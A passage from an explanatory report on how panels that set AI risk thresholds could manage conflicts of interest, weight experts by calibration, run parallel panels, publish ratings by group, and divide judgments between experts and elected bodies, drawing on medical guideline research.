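The breaches probably did little damage. Even if every conflicted voter had sided with the majority, removing their votes would have left six of the eight results unchanged. In one of the other two, a drug won by nine votes, with 18 conflicted members voting. Of those 18, five had ties only to makers of the winning drug, four only to the maker of aspirin, which was part of the rival treatment, and nine to both. Keeping conflicted members to a minority evidently gave some protection when recusal failed.

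Outside scrutiny seems to improve enforcement of conflict-of-interest rules. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which publishes widely used American cancer guidelines, limits what panel members may receive from companies to $20,000 a year from any one and $50,000 in total, excluding research funding, travel and meals. *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest* (Saririan, Bhamidipati and colleagues, 2024) compared the network's panel lists with a public database of payments to doctors. In 2014 and 2015, more than 80 per cent of members who exceeded a limit stayed for at least another year. In 2016, researchers drew attention to apparent violations. From 2017 to 2020, 47 per cent of members who exceeded a limit stayed, compared with 89 per cent of those within the limits. But the network did not become noticeably stricter about whom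 it appointed.

There appears to be no similar database of what AI companies pay outside experts. Outsiders would therefore struggle to check compliance with rules such as Anthropic's ban on reviewers who have a financial interest in the company.

Organisations with stricter conflict-of-interest policies also tend to make fewer favourable recommendations. In *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Campsall, Colizza and colleagues (2016) asked organisations which of 18 procedures they used to manage conflicts of interest. Each additional procedure was associated with 9 per cent fewer recommendations in favour of patented products and 32 per cent more against them. By that estimate, an organisation with five more procedures than another would make about 38 per cent fewer favourable recommendations.

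The procedures may not be the cause of the fewer favourable recommendations. Of the 41 organisations that said they required a majority of panel members to be free of conflicts of interest, 25 had published a guideline whose disclosures showed that most members had conflicts. Having many procedures may also partly reflect an organisation's general scepticism about new products. Fewer favourable recommendations do not necessarily mean better recommendations.

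*Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis may cause more harm than benefit* reports that most hospital patients qualified for preventive blood thinners under the blood-clot guideline's previous edition, whose first author had ties to several manufacturers. The organisers restricted that author's role in the new edition. *Guideline conflict of interest management and methodology heavily impacts on the strength* (Agoritsas, Neumann and colleagues, 2017) compared the two editions and concluded that conflict management and methodology had a large effect on the strength of the recommendations. Because both changed at once, the comparison can't separate their effects.

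### Weighting experts by measured accuracy

Cooke's method, also known as the classical model, gives more weight to experts who have shown they can estimate well. Along with the main questions, organisers ask calibration questions, whose answers they know or will soon learn. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* describes the calibration questions as closely related to the main ones. For each question, an expert typically gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90 per cent of the time.

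Each expert then receives two scores. The accuracy score is high if the true answers fall inside and outside the ranges about as often as they should. The information score is high if the ranges are narrow. Organisers give no weight to experts below an accuracy cutoff. For the rest, they multiply the two scores and scale the products to add up to 1. Suppose one expert scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for information, and another scores 0.05 and 2. The products are 0.5 and 0.1, so the first expert gets 83 per cent of the weight and the second 17 per cent, although the second gave narrower ranges.

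Testing the weights on the same questions that produced them would make the method look better than it is. Eggstaff and colleagues therefore took 62 past studies and divided each study's calibration questions into two groups in every possible way, using one group to set the weights and the other to score the combined estimate. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* treats the results as clear support for performance weights over equal ones. Researchers who had used the method to estimate sea-level rise wrote it in reply to Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal, so they were hardly neutral. The test also judged the estimates by the method's own combined score. The results are good evidence that the weights carry over to new questions of the same kind, but a government that mainly fears underestimating a disaster might want a different score.

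With ten calibration questions, an expert's score can also depend a lot on luck. If one expert ends up with most of the weight, the conclusion depends more on whether that person was invited. The World Health Organization's study of which foods cause disease, *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, calculated its results a second time with equal weights, so readers can see how much the weighting matters.

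An AI panel could use laboratory trials as calibration questions. In the trial with 153 novices, the virologists' predictions were furthest from the result, so the panel would probably have given their judgments less weight. But that trial tested what novices can do in a laboratory, and a virologist who misjudged it might still know best how far a given virus would spread. The method also can't help decide how much risk is acceptable, because that question has no true answer to score experts against.

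### Parallel panels

Organisers can also give the same question to several panels that work separately. This reduces the effect of chance, which can lead even panels of the same make-up to different conclusions. In the surgical illustration, two panels with the same surgeon majority disagreed 28 per cent of the time. If the organiser took the majority verdict of three such panels, a repeat of the whole exercise would give a different verdict 14 per cent of the time.

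A single panel of 27 would do slightly better still, but nobody could tell how much its discussion had shaped the answer. If only one of the two groups in SaferAI's pilot had met, its narrow range of estimates would have looked like reliable agreement.

For an AI threshold, each panel would need the same test results and instructions, and no members in common. The organiser should also decide in advance what happens if the panels disagree, for example that the developer keeps the stricter safeguards until further tests resolve the disagreement. Otherwise, whoever receives the conclusions can pick the more convenient one.

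Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants favoured a similar approach to risk models, in which several teams would each build their own. Two models might give very different totals for yearly damage but rank the same safeguard as most useful, which could be enough to act on. But the teams' agreement would mean little if they all relied on the same flawed experiment.

### Published ratings and results without each group

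When a panel publishes only its conclusion, readers can't tell how close the decision was. The US National Institutes of Health allowed minority reports at its consensus conferences, but Coulter and colleagues note that the agency strongly encouraged members to agree. RAND panels instead record each member's private rating, so organisers can report the spread of ratings and recalculate the result under a different rule.

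No study discussed here tested whether publishing individual ratings changes what members conclude. Publishing members' names with their ratings would make undeclared conflicts of interest easier to detect, but would also expose members to pressure from employers and colleagues. A panel could instead publish each rating with the member's profession and type of employer, although colleagues might still recognise people on a panel of nine.

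If ratings are labelled by group, anyone can recalculate the result with each group left out. In an invented example, a government's limit is 100 additional expected deaths a year from a model. Three company employees estimate 20, 40 and 60, three academics estimate 90, 150 and 200, and three government analysts estimate 70, 120 and 300.

| Members counted | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 90 | 117 |
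| Without company employees | 135 | 155 |
| Without academics | 65 | 102 |
| Without government analysts | 75 | 93 |

The panel's median estimate is under the limit only because the company employees are included, and its mean is over the limit only because the government analysts are included. The government would know to ask why the employees' estimates are so low and why one analyst estimated 300.

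The recalculation doesn't show who is right, and it can exaggerate a group's importance. There are 84 ways to remove three of these nine people, and 38 of those ways would push the median over 100. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that working for a company matters, because it mostly reflects how close the original median was to the limit.

A Japanese panel on gout ran this check in practice. Its rules let members who had received moderate sums from companies discuss the recommendations but not vote. Hisatome, Hamada and colleagues (2023) report in *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict* that eight such members cast experimental votes on three questions about drugs that lower uric acid, alongside 18 members whose votes counted. Most of each group favoured the drugs for patients with kidney disease. Both groups opposed them for patients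 with high blood pressure or heart failure, and the members with conflicts of interest were if anything more strongly opposed.

Counting the conflicted members' votes would not have changed the direction of any recommendation. But those members knew that their votes would not count and that researchers would analyse how they voted, so they had a reason to appear strict. A better test would keep members from knowing in advance whose votes would count.

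### Experts estimate, elected bodies decide

Another proposal would have experts estimate the harm and a legislature or a citizens' panel decide how much to accept. A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and discuss it before making a recommendation. California's legislature did part of this when it set a casualty figure but not an acceptable probability.

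None of the studies discussed here tested this division on an AI threshold. McClellan and Brook's study of neck-artery surgery suggests that the division could change conclusions, because most of the doctors' overall ratings did not clearly match what their own estimates implied.

The main objection is that estimates contain value judgments too. Anterola and colleagues estimate, for illustration, that AI would add $67.9 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks if it did nothing to help defenders, and $30.7 billion if it offset three-quarters of the added harm from common attacks such as phishing. Someone who especially fears underestimating the danger has a reason to prefer the first assumption.

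One proposed threshold for biological weapons would apply if AI multiplied an attacker's chance of success by more than a set amount, such as two, at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios. Using the 90th percentile instead of the median is a decision to be cautious, even though it looks like a technical setting.

This weakens the proposal but doesn't defeat it. The elected body could choose the percentile, the harms to count and the baseline, and the experts could report how the answer changes with each assumption they had to make themselves. Some value judgments would remain hidden, but probably fewer than when a panel announces only that a model is safe enough.

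A citizens' panel's conclusions can also depend on who sits on it. If 55 per cent of the public prefers the stricter of two limits, a randomly chosen panel of 51 people would start with a majority for the looser one about a quarter of the time. A legislature has a stronger claim to decide for everyone, but AI companies can lobby it.

### Who should sit on AI panels, and at what cost

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues called for panels on biological risk to combine three kinds of expertise. Biosecurity experts would judge what a test score means for real attacks, weapons experts would judge whether a threat scenario is realistic, and biodefence practitioners would judge how well the barriers at each stage work.

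They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. The first mostly requires information, which AI can supply, while later ones depend more on materials, practical skill or getting past safety checks. Specialists in only one stage could badly misjudge the others. If a stage has three independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, attackers who try all of them will get through 27 per cent of the time. A panel that knew of only one route would put the figure at 10 per cent, underestimating the danger by almost a factor of three.

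The advice is sensible, but nobody can check it against outcomes because there have been almost no sophisticated modern attacks. For the same reason, Anterola and colleagues emphasize training panel members to estimate well and using a structured process to draw out their disagreements.

Suitable people are scarce, and the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report found that experts with deep knowledge of both a field and AI are especially rare. If only about one in five agreed to take part, as in SaferAI's ransomware study, filling three parallel panels of nine would mean approaching about 130 people, before excluding anyone for a conflict of interest. Workshop participants also advised that no organisation should both sell services to a developer and audit it, which would rule out some of the most experienced evaluators. It may be better to let such people present evidence and answer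 questions without voting, as the Guidelines International Network allows, provided someone enforces the ban on voting.

Details of a biological scenario could help an attacker, so the workshop's participants favoured sharing general findings widely and sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. A panel could still publish its members' final estimates and the results recalculated with each group left out in turn, since an attacker could learn little from those numbers.

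Broad participation also takes time. Participants expected it to increase legitimacy but make agreement harder and give interested parties more chances to apply pressure. Three expert panels and a citizens' panel could not have acted as fast as OpenAI did over Astra, so they are better suited to deciding whether to lift restrictions than whether to impose them.

Dividing the work can also blur responsibility. If experts estimate the harm, legislators set the limit and a company applies it, each can blame the others when a dangerous model is released. Some participants wanted developers to produce the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge them, which would at least make clear who must supply the evidence. A law could require one named official to sign each release decision and explain any departure from the panel's estimate.
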